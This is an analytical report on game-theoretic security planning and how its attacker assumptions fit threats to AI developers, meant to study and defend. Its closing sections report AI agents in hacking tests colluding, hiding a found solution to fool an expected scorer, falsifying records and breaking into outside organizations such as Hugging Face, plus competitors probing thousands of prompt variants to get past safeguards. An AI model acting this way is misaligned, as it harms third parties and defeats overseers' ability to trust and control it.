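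The U.S. Coast Guard's web page on PROTECT describes the Boston station as still using the tool, with wider release to come after tests in New York and Los Angeles. The same text appears in an archive from October 2012, so it does not establish current use. Maya counts six years of past use, so the tool probably remained in use until at least 2017. In 2020, PAWS was being built into SMART, a program that more than 800 protected areas use to record patrols. That figure does not show how many parks plan patrols with PAWS.

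A tool can fall out of use without having failed, since contracts expire and the officers who championed it move on. ARMOR's case is still odd, because the upgraded version cost about $50,000 a year in fees and supposedly saved $3 million. If the airport gave it up, either something replaced it or the police valued it much less than the analysts did.

### What the tools that agencies adopted have in common

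In each case the defender could list the targets. Airport staff know their terminals and entrance roads, and the air marshals know every flight. Even then, the Coast Guard team looked for a simple port to start with. An AI developer can list its assets too, but the routes an attacker could take to them are much harder to list, and a patrol schedule can't account for a route that nobody has thought of.

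The agencies also had to decide each day or week where to send officers, dogs or boats they already had. A tool could therefore change the allocation without new purchases, which is why ARMOR cost only about $1 million over more than a decade, including the research behind it. Repeating the decision also let users see quickly whether a schedule was workable, as the Los Angeles rail police did. Someone who hardens a pipeline once gets no such feedback. The petroleum reserve study dealt with a one-time decision like this, and many of an AI developer's largest decisions are also made once, such as whether to build an isolated network for its weights.

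The people who received the schedules could also act on them. *PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012), the main paper on the Coast Guard's tool, has eight authors, half of whom worked for the Coast Guard. By contrast, Brown and colleagues found that the owners of critical infrastructure had little economic incentive to protect it against attack, and suggested subsidies, tax changes and regulation. A security team at an AI developer that can reschedule its own log reviews is like the airport police. If it needs a research division to accept slower work or a board to pay for new buildings, it is more like the analysts who studied the petroleum reserve.

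Such a team could also evaluate its schedule better than the airport police could. Real thefts of weights would be far too rare to use for comparing schedules, but the team could alternate a computed schedule with its usual one, as in the fare-evasion test, and have its own testers try to get past both without knowing which is running. That would give it dozens of attempts a year to compare, but the comparison would only cover attackers as skilled and patient as its testers.

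## What the models assume about the attacker's rationality

All the plans in the earlier sections depend on a description of the attacker, which has five parts:

- The attacker knows the defenses.
- The attacker works out the best response to them.
- The attacker wants what the model assumes.
- The attacker has the budget that the model assumes.
- The attacker moves once.

Few real attackers fit all five assumptions, which are usually justified as cautious. Brown and colleagues call it "strong but prudent" to assume an attacker who understands the system perfectly and exploits it as well as possible, because the defender "can suffer no worse" if the attacker knows less or attacks badly. Whether that is true depends on the model.

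### When a perfect attacker is the worst one

If the model is zero-sum and has the attacker's budget right, an attacker who misjudges the defenses, miscalculates or wants something else can't cause more than the worst-case loss, since no available attack exceeds it. In the subway city, with guards at the stations worth 10 and 8, a single well-planned attack causes a loss of 6. A badly planned one hits the station worth 5 or a guarded station, and causes a smaller loss.

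Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, proved a related result about an attacker who might choose any target nearly as good as the best one. In a zero-sum game, a defender who prepares for the most harmful of those choices gets the same plan as one who prepares for a perfect attacker, because the defender gains whatever the attacker loses by a mistake.

The argument can fail when the two sides value the targets differently. Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets. Target A is worth 10 to the attacker and 1 to the defender. Target B is worth 5 to the attacker and 100 to the defender. An attack on a guarded target fails, with no penalty to the attacker.

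Let c be the share of time the guard spends at B, with the rest at A. The attacker expects to gain 10c from attacking A and 5(1 − c) from attacking B, so A is the better target whenever c is above 1/3. The defender wants the attacker to choose A and wants to guard A as much as possible, so the best choice is c = 1/3, with a predicted loss of 0.33. But if the attacker picks B, the defender's expected loss is 100 × 2/3, or 66.7.

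The problem remains without the tie at c = 1/3. With c = 0.4, the attacker prefers A by 4 to 3, but the defender still loses 60 if the attacker picks B.

The alternative is to ignore what the attacker wants and solve a zero-sum model based on the defender's own losses. The expected loss is c at A and 100(1 − c) at B. These are equal at c = 100/101, so the guard spends about 99 percent of the time at B, and the expected loss is about 0.99 whichever target is attacked. This worst-case plan minimizes the largest expected loss the attacker can cause. Its expected loss is 0.66 higher than the first plan's if the attacker behaves as predicted, but it is the better plan if the chance of an attack on B is above 1 in 101.

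The perfectly rational attacker in this example is almost harmless, and the first plan leaves B open precisely because that attacker wouldn't want it.

### What happens when the other premises fail

An attacker who has watched the defenses only briefly can be more dangerous than one who knows them exactly. Under the first plan, the guard is at A two days in three, so an attacker who watches for three days has a 30 percent chance of seeing the guard at A every time. That attacker concludes that A is always guarded and attacks B. Even if all the others choose A, the expected loss is about 20. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) proves more generally that, outside zero-sum games, the best random policy is not robust when the attacker sees only a limited number of past assignments. The worst-case plan still loses at most 0.99, whatever past assignments the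 attacker has seen. But an attacker who finds out where the guard is today can get around any random plan, including this one.

Errors about what the attacker wants don't affect the worst-case plan, which uses only the defender's losses. In other models, the effect of an error depends on its direction as well as its size. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and three targets that matter equally to the defender. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the best plan splits the guard evenly between the first two. A defender who estimates the values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gets the same plan. If the estimates are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, the errors are half as large, but the guard spends about a quarter of the time at the third target, which raises the expected loss from 0.50 to 0.63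 of a target.

A wrong budget causes problems even in zero-sum models. One example is the version of the subway city in which the largest station needs both guard teams.

| Number of attacks | Loss when guarding the 10 | Loss when guarding the 8 and the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 |

A city that plans for one attack and suffers three loses 19, instead of the 15 it would have lost by planning for three. Overestimating the attacker is safer, but it can also increase the loss. A city that plans for three attacks and suffers one loses 10, which is less than the 15 it expected but more than the 8 it would have lost by planning for one. Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of attacker budgets and using common sense to choose among the results. For power grids, they suggest that ten simultaneous attacks on substations in one region might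 be a suitably conservative limit.

The expected loss also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. In this report's first example, the developer guards its weights and the attacker makes one attempt, so the worst-case loss is $30 million. Suppose the attacker instead has ten independent attempts, and each asset can be lost only once. The most harmful split, three attempts at the endpoint and seven at the weights, gives an expected loss of about $105 million. Guarding the weights is still the better choice, but the one-attempt model understates the loss by more than two thirds.

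### Replacing the perfect attacker

Researchers have developed several ways to plan for attackers who are uncertain or imperfect. One is to list several types of attacker and give each a probability:

minimize over x in X [ Σₗ pₗ L(x, yₗ(x)) ]

Here pₗ is the probability that the attacker is of type l, and yₗ(x) is that type's best response to the defense x. Los Angeles airport used a solver for such problems, called DOBSS, to schedule its patrols. The method assumes that each type responds perfectly, so it accounts for uncertainty about the attacker's aims but not for the attacker's mistakes. Finding the best defense is also NP-hard when there are several types.

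In the example with targets A and B, suppose the attacker has probability p of being a saboteur who only wants to hurt the defender, and otherwise has the original values. For c between 1/3 and 100/101, the expected loss is (1 − p)c + 100p(1 − c). This is linear in c, so the best plan is always at one end of the range. The defender should use the first plan if p is below 1/101 and the worst-case plan if p is above it, so the defender only needs to know whether saboteurs make up more than about 1 percent of attackers.

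A defender who can't put probabilities on types may still be able to give ranges for the attacker's values. Suppose target i has coverage xᵢ and is worth between lowᵢ and highᵢ to the attacker. A rational attacker might choose it only if

highᵢ(1 − xᵢ) ≥ lowⱼ(1 − xⱼ) for every other target j

The defender then minimizes the largest loss over the targets that meet this condition. If A is worth 8 to 12 and B is worth 3 to 8, the guard has to spend just over half the time at B to be sure the attacker prefers A. As the ranges widen, more targets meet the condition, and eventually the result is the worst-case plan. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2017) applies the same idea to games with several moves, including games against opponents who look only a few moves ahead.

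Pita, Jain and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the attacker may choose any target within ε of the best one. With ε = 2, the guard spends 47 percent of the time at B. The weakness is the sharp cutoff, since the plan gives no protection against a mistake that costs the attacker 2.1. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the cutoff with a proportional limit in a method called MATCH. If y* is the attacker's best target and U is the attacker's expected gain, the plan must satisfy

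L(x, i) − L(x, y*) ≤ β [U(y*) − U(i)] for every target i that the defender doesn't guard all the time

With β = 1, an attacker's mistake can't hurt the defender more than it hurts the attacker. With β = 0, the defender gets the same guarantee as under the worst-case plan, and a very large β gives the plan for a perfectly rational attacker.

### Quantal response

The methods above limit the harm from mistakes without predicting how often attackers make them. Quantal response, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, does predict this. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of an attack on target i is

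qᵢ = e^(λUᵢ) / Σₖ e^(λUₖ), where Uᵢ = xᵢPᵢ + (1 − xᵢ)Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the attacker's reward for hitting target i when it is unguarded, and Pᵢ is the penalty for hitting it when it is guarded. The parameter λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker's choice approaches the best response. If λ is 0.77, the attacker is about 2.2 times as likely to attack one target as another when its expected gain is one point higher.

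The first plan for targets A and B does very badly under quantal response. It makes the two targets equally attractive, so half of the attacks hit B whatever λ is, and the expected loss is 33.5.

Two refinements change what the attacker responds to. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, added a bonus for the least-guarded target, because people are drawn to the option most likely to succeed. They replaced λUᵢ with λᵤUᵢ + λₛSᵢ, where Sᵢ is 1 for the least-guarded target and 0 for the others. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, dropped expected gain altogether. In their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), the exponent is a simple weighted sum:

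w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ

SUQR's weights on coverage, reward and penalty are −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15, estimated from the choices of 33 people. With these weights, ten extra percentage points of coverage deter an attacker about as much as taking 2.7 points off the reward. A perfectly rational attacker would multiply probabilities by payoffs, but SUQR adds them up with these weights, which may be closer to how people make quick decisions.

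The table applies these methods to targets A and B, using two values of λ that Nguyen and colleagues estimated from experiments.

| Assumption about the attacker | Guard's time at B | Loss if the attacker picks A | Loss if the attacker picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with known values | 33% | 0.33 | 66.7 |
| May pick anything within 2 of the best | 47% | 0.47 | 53 |
| Perfect, with values in the ranges above | 50% | 0.50 | 50 |
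| Quantal response, λ = 0.91 | 77% | 0.77 | 23 |
| Quantal response, λ = 0.77 | 82% | 0.82 | 18 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 91% | 0.91 | 9.5 |
| None (worst-case plan) | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Protecting B requires giving up so little here that a defender has little reason to choose anything except the worst-case plan. The intermediate methods are more useful when worst-case planning requires giving up a lot, which usually happens when the defender's losses are similar across targets but the attacker has strong preferences.

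### Experiments with human attackers

Most of the evidence on how people depart from perfect rationality in security games comes from online games modeled on Los Angeles airport. The player sees eight gates, one for each terminal, and knows that three are guarded. For each gate, the screen shows the probability of a guard, the reward for choosing the gate if it is unguarded, and the penalty for being caught. The player picks one gate and wins or loses a small amount of money.

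Pita, Jain and colleagues ran an early experiment with 218 people over 2,960 games, varying how much the players could observe before choosing. The plan that did best allowed for near-best choices and for anchoring, the tendency to treat all possibilities as equally likely until evidence suggests otherwise. The plan that assumed a perfect attacker sometimes did worse than very simple plans.

Yang and colleagues tested ten plans on each of seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 players for each combination. A perfectly rational player would choose the gate with the highest expected gain. Between 67 and 73 percent of players chose a different one, compared with the 87.5 percent expected from random guessing. Quantal response always assigns the highest probability to that same gate, so it is wrong just as often when used to predict a single choice. However, it better predicts how the remaining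 choices are spread. The distance between its predictions and the actual choices was about 0.2, compared with almost 0.8 for perfect rationality.

Plans based on quantal response gave the defender a significantly better average result than the worst-case plan for all seven sets of payoffs, and beat the plan for a perfect attacker for six. But the worst-case plan usually had the best result against the most damaging individual player, and the plan for a perfect attacker had one of the worst. One target, much like target B, offered players a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10, so two of the methods guarded it at most 5 percent of the time. About 10 percent of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6.

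The next two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether to predict attackers' behavior. Pita, John and colleagues tested MATCH against quantal response with 363 people and 8,823 games. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH was significantly better in 42, quantal response was significantly better in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. In 83 of the 100, the players' choices did not fit the quantal response predictions. The best value of λ also ranged from 0.01 to 1.39 across 15 sets of payoffs, so an estimate from one situation may not apply to another. Even with λ estimated separately for each of the 15, MATCH was better in 8 and tied with quantal response in 7, but the researchers had picked those 15 from the cases where MATCH had already done better.

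Nguyen and colleagues then tested SUQR in 11,102 games with 547 people. Its predictions fit the participants' choices in 51 percent of a separate 100 payoff sets, compared with 8 percent for ordinary quantal response. Plans based on SUQR beat MATCH in 13 of 22 sets and lost in one. When MATCH used the same weighted sum and a tuned β, SUQR had five wins and three losses. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* also found that SUQR clearly outperformed ordinary quantal response in a game about opportunistic crime, and that adding a nonlinear weighting of probabilities improved it further.

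Security professionals made mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues had 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit play the game. Their estimated λ was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for online workers, so they were closer to perfect rationality but still far from it. The SUQR plan, whose weights came from online workers, still did better against them than the plan for a perfect attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant in 19. Its lead over MATCH was smaller, with six wins, three losses and 13 ties.

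These experiments show that a defender shouldn't count on attackers to find their best response, but they are weaker evidence of how large or frequent real attackers' mistakes are. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, players took an average of 28 minutes for 40 games, or 42 seconds per decision, and earned a cent per point. A team planning a serious attack has longer to think and more reason to check its work. It also has to discover the probabilities and payoffs that the game shows its players, which could lead to larger mistakes. Overlapping groups of researchers ran the four airport experiments, and their newest method performed best in each one, so the ranking of the methods is less certain than the finding that people make mistakes.

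### Learning from past attacks

A defender who faces frequent attacks can estimate the attackers' behavior instead of assuming it. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the λ or weights that make the recorded attacks most probable. The defender then finds the best plan against the estimated attacker.

The most accurate model does not always give the best plan, as the example with three targets showed. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues therefore trained a model to maximize the defender's expected result directly. On data from human players, the usual method's error in predicting attacks was 2 to 20 percent lower, but it led to worse defenses. Training on the defender's result helped most when data were scarce and the attacker's values differed widely between targets.

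Learning from the attacker's behavior also gives the attacker a reason to mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies a defender who tries different plans, observes the attacker's responses and infers the attacker's values. Its example has one guard and two targets, A and B, each worth 1 to the defender. The attacker values A at 3 and B at 1.

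| What the attacker's behavior suggests | Guard's time at A | Attacker's gain from A | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values: A is worth 3, B is worth 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| False values: both are worth 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The attacker acts throughout the learning period as if the two targets were equally valuable. The defender responds by splitting the guard's time evenly, and the attacker hits A. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would be indifferent between them and could also hit A, so the defender can't detect the deception. The deception doubles the attacker's gain and the defender's loss.

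The even split is also the worst-case plan. Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who fakes its values can always get its best result by choosing some that lead the defender to the worst-case plan. The defender could have calculated that plan without observing any attacks, so it gains nothing by learning from them.

The defender can respond by choosing in advance a policy for using what it learns. In the example, it could guard B slightly less than the estimated values recommend, say 49 percent of the time instead of 50. An attacker who keeps up the pretense must then hit B, for a gain of about 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 from behaving honestly. Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm for finding the best policy when there is a finite list of possible attackers. In their simulations, ignoring manipulation usually caused the defender only a small loss. The loss was much larger when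 the list included an attacker whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the others could then imitate that attacker. The best policy recovered most of the loss, and sometimes nearly all of it.

A defender who plans with payoff ranges or fixed type probabilities avoids this manipulation by not learning from the attacker, though Gan and colleagues note that the resulting plans are weaker. The defender loses this protection if it uses past attacks to set the ranges or probabilities.

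Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps up the pretense, because dropping it would alert the defender and complicate the interaction. An attacker who needs only one success could drop it, having little reason to worry about alerting the defender. In the example with targets A and B, a patient saboteur could attack A until the defender was confident that A was the real goal, and then attack B, with an expected loss to the defender of 66.7. The worst-case plan gives such an attacker nothing to exploit, but the defender loses 0.66 for every attack on A.

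## How well the assumptions fit attackers of AI systems

RAND's five classes sort attackers by budget. An analyst building a defender-attacker model must also estimate attackers' aims and how they choose, and attackers with similar budgets can differ widely on both. The table shows how well the five assumptions fit five kinds of attacker. Its column on aims shows for which attackers the worst-case loss is a good prediction and for which it is only an upper limit.

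| Attacker | Knows the defenses? | Finds the best response? | Gains what the developer loses? | Budget | Moves once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Mostly, after long preparation | Usually | Nearly, for sabotage; partly, for theft | Very large, hard to estimate | No |
| Criminals | Learn them by trying | Take the easiest victim | Mainly when they extort the victim | Small, but AI stretches it | No |
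| Insiders | Yes, in their own area | Often | Depends on the motive | Little money, a lot of access | Usually |
| Competitors | Learn them by testing | Yes, by experiment | Partly | Large | No |
| AI agents | Often wrong about them | Search hard, but for their task's goal | Rarely | Whatever computing power they have | No |

### States

States come closest to the attacker that infrastructure models assume. They can study a developer for years, recruit its staff and pay specialists to plan. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, probably Russian state spies, that used Claude against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days analyzing the design.

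It also had AI agents check whether security products could detect its tools, and alter the tools until no product could. A new detection rule used to give defenders time, but Anthropic thinks that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past new rules faster than defenders can write them. A bilevel model still suits an isolated network that takes years to build, but it is a poor fit for detection rules because the defender soon has to move again.

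A state's goal in attacking an AI developer depends partly on how advanced its own AI is. A state that is far behind gains a lot from stealing model weights. The developer keeps its model and loses only its lead, so the state's gain and the developer's loss may differ widely. A state whose AI is nearly as advanced as the developer's gains little from stealing weights and may prefer to sabotage the developer's next training run. That attack is close to zero-sum because its whole purpose is to delay the developer.

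Suppose a developer has one review team, which can watch either the weights or the training run on any given day. Any attack on the asset it is watching fails. Theft of the weights would cost the developer $60 million, and sabotage of the training run would cost $90 million. A state that is behind in AI values theft at 60 and sabotage at 20, while a state that is level values theft at 10 and sabotage at 90. These numbers are invented.

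| The developer plans for | Team's time on the weights | Expected loss if the state is behind ($ million) | Expected loss if the state is level ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state that is behind | 75% | 15 | 67.5 |
| A state that is level | 10% | 54 | 9 |
| The worst case | 40% | 36 | 36 |

In the top two rows, the state that the developer planned for is indifferent between the two attacks, and the losses are calculated as if it chooses the one the developer expects. The plan for a state that is behind has the lowest average loss if the probability of facing such a state is above 60 percent, and the plan for a state that is level has the lowest if the probability is below that. The worst-case plan never has the lowest average loss, but it is the only one that keeps the loss under $50 million against both states.

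The team in the example can also spend too much time protecting the weights. If it spends more than 75 percent of its time on them, even the state that is behind switches to sabotage, and the expected loss jumps from $15 million to more than $67 million.

A real state would have a further reason to choose between spying and sabotage. A spy who hopes to copy the finished model needs the training run to succeed, and sabotage could expose the spy's access. A state that is already reading a developer's files may therefore delay sabotage.

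Being publicly named doesn't seem to deter such groups. Anthropic's attribution matched earlier public reporting on a group known as Midnight Blizzard, which evidently kept operating after others had named it. States may fear retaliation for sabotage more than for spying, but this is hard to judge because there appears to be no public case of a state sabotaging a frontier training run.

### Criminals and AI-assisted attackers

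Criminals want money and often start without a particular victim in mind. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They gathered credentials in bulk and followed up on the ones that worked. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took data belonging to roughly 200 customers of one software provider.

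The value of a developer's assets is a poor predictor of what these attackers will take. The model's weights may be worth the most, but a gang without the hardware to run them would have to find a buyer, and customer records are easier to turn into money. Extortion brings the attacker's gain closer to the developer's loss, because victims will pay more to prevent a more harmful leak. Access to a model is also useful to criminals. One attacker used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

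AI lets criminals do more with the same budget. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking frameworks built to test defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, which makes their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. But the NCSC also said that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses, and that the tools provide nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get.

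On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that similar campaigns had been under way worldwide since at least October, with government and law enforcement among the targets. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order. It lists typical signs of these attacks, including fast decisions, rapid changes to requests that fail, and the use of credentials found along the way. These signs fit an attacker who works out a new response after every obstacle. The FBI did not identify the attackers (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), so some of them may work for states.

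Developers also find it harder to tell what kind of attacker they are facing. Anthropic writes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. This is a problem for models that give each type of attacker a probability. A developer that updates those probabilities after each intrusion could easily mistake a lone criminal for a state.

Estimates of criminals' goals may stay accurate longer than estimates of their capabilities. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. A developer would then mainly need to update its estimates of attackers' budgets and number of attempts.

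Cost can deter criminals, since they have no reason to make an attempt that costs more than it is likely to earn. Automation weakens this deterrence, because an attempt that costs almost nothing can be worth making even if it will probably fail. But if attackers still rely on familiar weaknesses, they will have few easy successes against a developer that does basic security well.

### Insiders

An insider often knows what the models assume every attacker knows. An engineer may know which servers hold the weights, which alerts nobody reads and whose logs the security team will check today. Random schedules lose much of their value against anyone who knows the day's assignment, whether through inside access or a leak.

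Insiders' aims vary more than those of any other group, so no single ranking of assets suits all of them. Someone who sells the weights for money wants much the same things as a criminal, while an insider recruited by a foreign intelligence service wants whatever that state wants. An employee with a grievance may want to embarrass the company, and one who thinks it is behaving dangerously may publish documents that no one would buy.

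Their options are easier to list, though, because one person usually has access to only part of a company. A developer can go through its job roles and ask what someone in each could take or damage alone. Two-person approval, which Anthropic uses for access to its weights, removes attacks from that list, but it doesn't stop two employees who cooperate.

Insiders are also the easiest attackers to deter, because their employer knows their names and most of them live where the police can arrest them. If someone offers an engineer $1 million to copy a file, and the engineer would count a conviction as a loss of $5 million, the bribe isn't worth taking when the chance of conviction is above 20 percent. Logs that only identify the thief afterward can therefore prevent a theft by an employee, though they would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Such logs would have no value in the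 subway and power-grid models, which count only whether an attack succeeds. Logs also won't deter an employee who plans to leave the country or doesn't mind getting caught.

### Competitors who copy a model by querying it

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic's September report named seven companies, including those three, and gave figures for five.

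| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
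| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The periods in the table differ, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the practice. Still, if Anthropic's figures are right, naming DeepSeek and Moonshot in February didn't stop them.

These figures come from Anthropic alone, and Chinese officials reject the accusations. China's Commerce Ministry called a related US government advisory groundless and described distillation as common practice, including in the United States, according to the Associated Press (2026). The ministry had already responded to claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, which came out in July, by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce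 Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

The companies have said less. Six did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the US advisory, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also reported no reply from Alibaba in June, and quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary training method, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic's complaint is stronger where it concerns false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys.

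Whether or not copying is fair practice, the copiers behave much like adaptive attackers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to another. One laboratory tested more than 12,000 variations of a request to find ones that got past Anthropic's defenses, then used those in a larger campaign.

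In the clearest case, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Protecting Anthropic's best model therefore moved much of the problem to another company.

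The assumption that an attack either succeeds or fails doesn't fit copying, because every exchange adds a little to the copy. The February figures average roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. If Anthropic had banned accounts twice as fast, the copiers would have needed about twice as many accounts to get the same data. A model of this attacker should therefore let the size of the attack vary and measure a defense by how much it adds to the cost of each exchange.

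A developer can also make each exchange less valuable to a copier. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training. This may discourage copying more than legal threats do, particularly if a government backs the copier. The US advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. According to Caixin Global (2026), the advisory also calls distillation the core of the companies' AI development strategy. A company that depends so heavily on copying would presumably pay a lot to continue.

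### The Hugging Face intrusion

Nobody chose the target in the best-known attack by AI agents. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that a system of autonomous agents had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials but had not tampered with public models. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records but did not learn which AI model was responsible.

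Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. They had been taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. It said the models had become "hyperfocused" and gone to extreme lengths to get the solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

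Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different account of the motive. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

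Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the proof for any task without breaking into anything. They held it back because they expected an automated checker to read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a checker, so the agents could have passed immediately. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the checker they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and less to steal the answers. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

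METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so its staff relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled its staff. The investigation covered events only up to July 13. Its findings are still much better evidence about motives than OpenAI's first statement, which came out before anyone had studied the records in this depth.

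### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models taking hacking tests had entered the systems of three real organizations. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic initially thought the models had believed the instructions.

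In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. Its researchers restarted some of the runs partway through with altered evidence to find out what would have stopped the models.

| Model | What it did | What made it stop, or would have |
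|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Only unambiguous evidence that the systems were real |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organizations' accounts | Realizing that the systems were real, although it continued in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Hints that nobody had authorized the attack made it much less likely to continue |
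| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models worked alone and did not try to hide what they did. Anthropic was judging its own products, and METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

### Are agents closer to the ideal attacker?

AI agents ought to be better than people at finding a best response, because they can search with little effort and make many attempts at once. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts, a single attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, but a hundred independent attempts have a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Copies of the same model may all try the same thing, though, and then the extra attempts would not improve the attacker's chances.

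OpenAI's agents partly overcame this. One noticed that too many others were duplicating work and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Few human gangs have so many members willing to do that. Agents also weighed the odds. One gave up an experiment after estimating a more than 20 percent chance that it would make the agent fail its own task and a less than 5 percent chance that it would help.

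However, the agents were calculating what would help them pass the test, and they all based that calculation on the same false belief about how OpenAI would score them. Under quantal response, attackers' errors scatter their choices across the targets, but hundreds of agents with the same false belief will all choose the same target.

The agents also did not behave like attackers who worry about cost or detection. On July 4, before the main incident, agents used an internal OpenAI system so heavily that it went down, which led to a security investigation. They tried to falsify their own records, and succeeded in about 7 percent of the transcripts, but in every case METR examined they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not to escape human notice.

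Their target would also have been hard to predict from a list of OpenAI's assets. The agents broke into another company for clues about a test instead of going for the weights, as a thief would have. The earlier example has the same problem, because the defender barely guards a target that a rational attacker shouldn't want. After July 13, the agents did get deeper into OpenAI's own systems. Worst-case planning still makes sense for credentials and administrator accounts, because access to them helps with almost any task.

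AI agents that work for hostile people are closer to the ideal attacker, because people set their goals and the agents can keep working without tiring. In most of the operations Anthropic reported, AI carried out much of the work while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

### Deterring an agent

The threat of disqualification deterred OpenAI's agents from submitting the proof they had found, even though no detector existed to catch them. But it pushed them into something far worse, a break-in at another company, much as airport metal detectors diverted some hijackers to other attacks.

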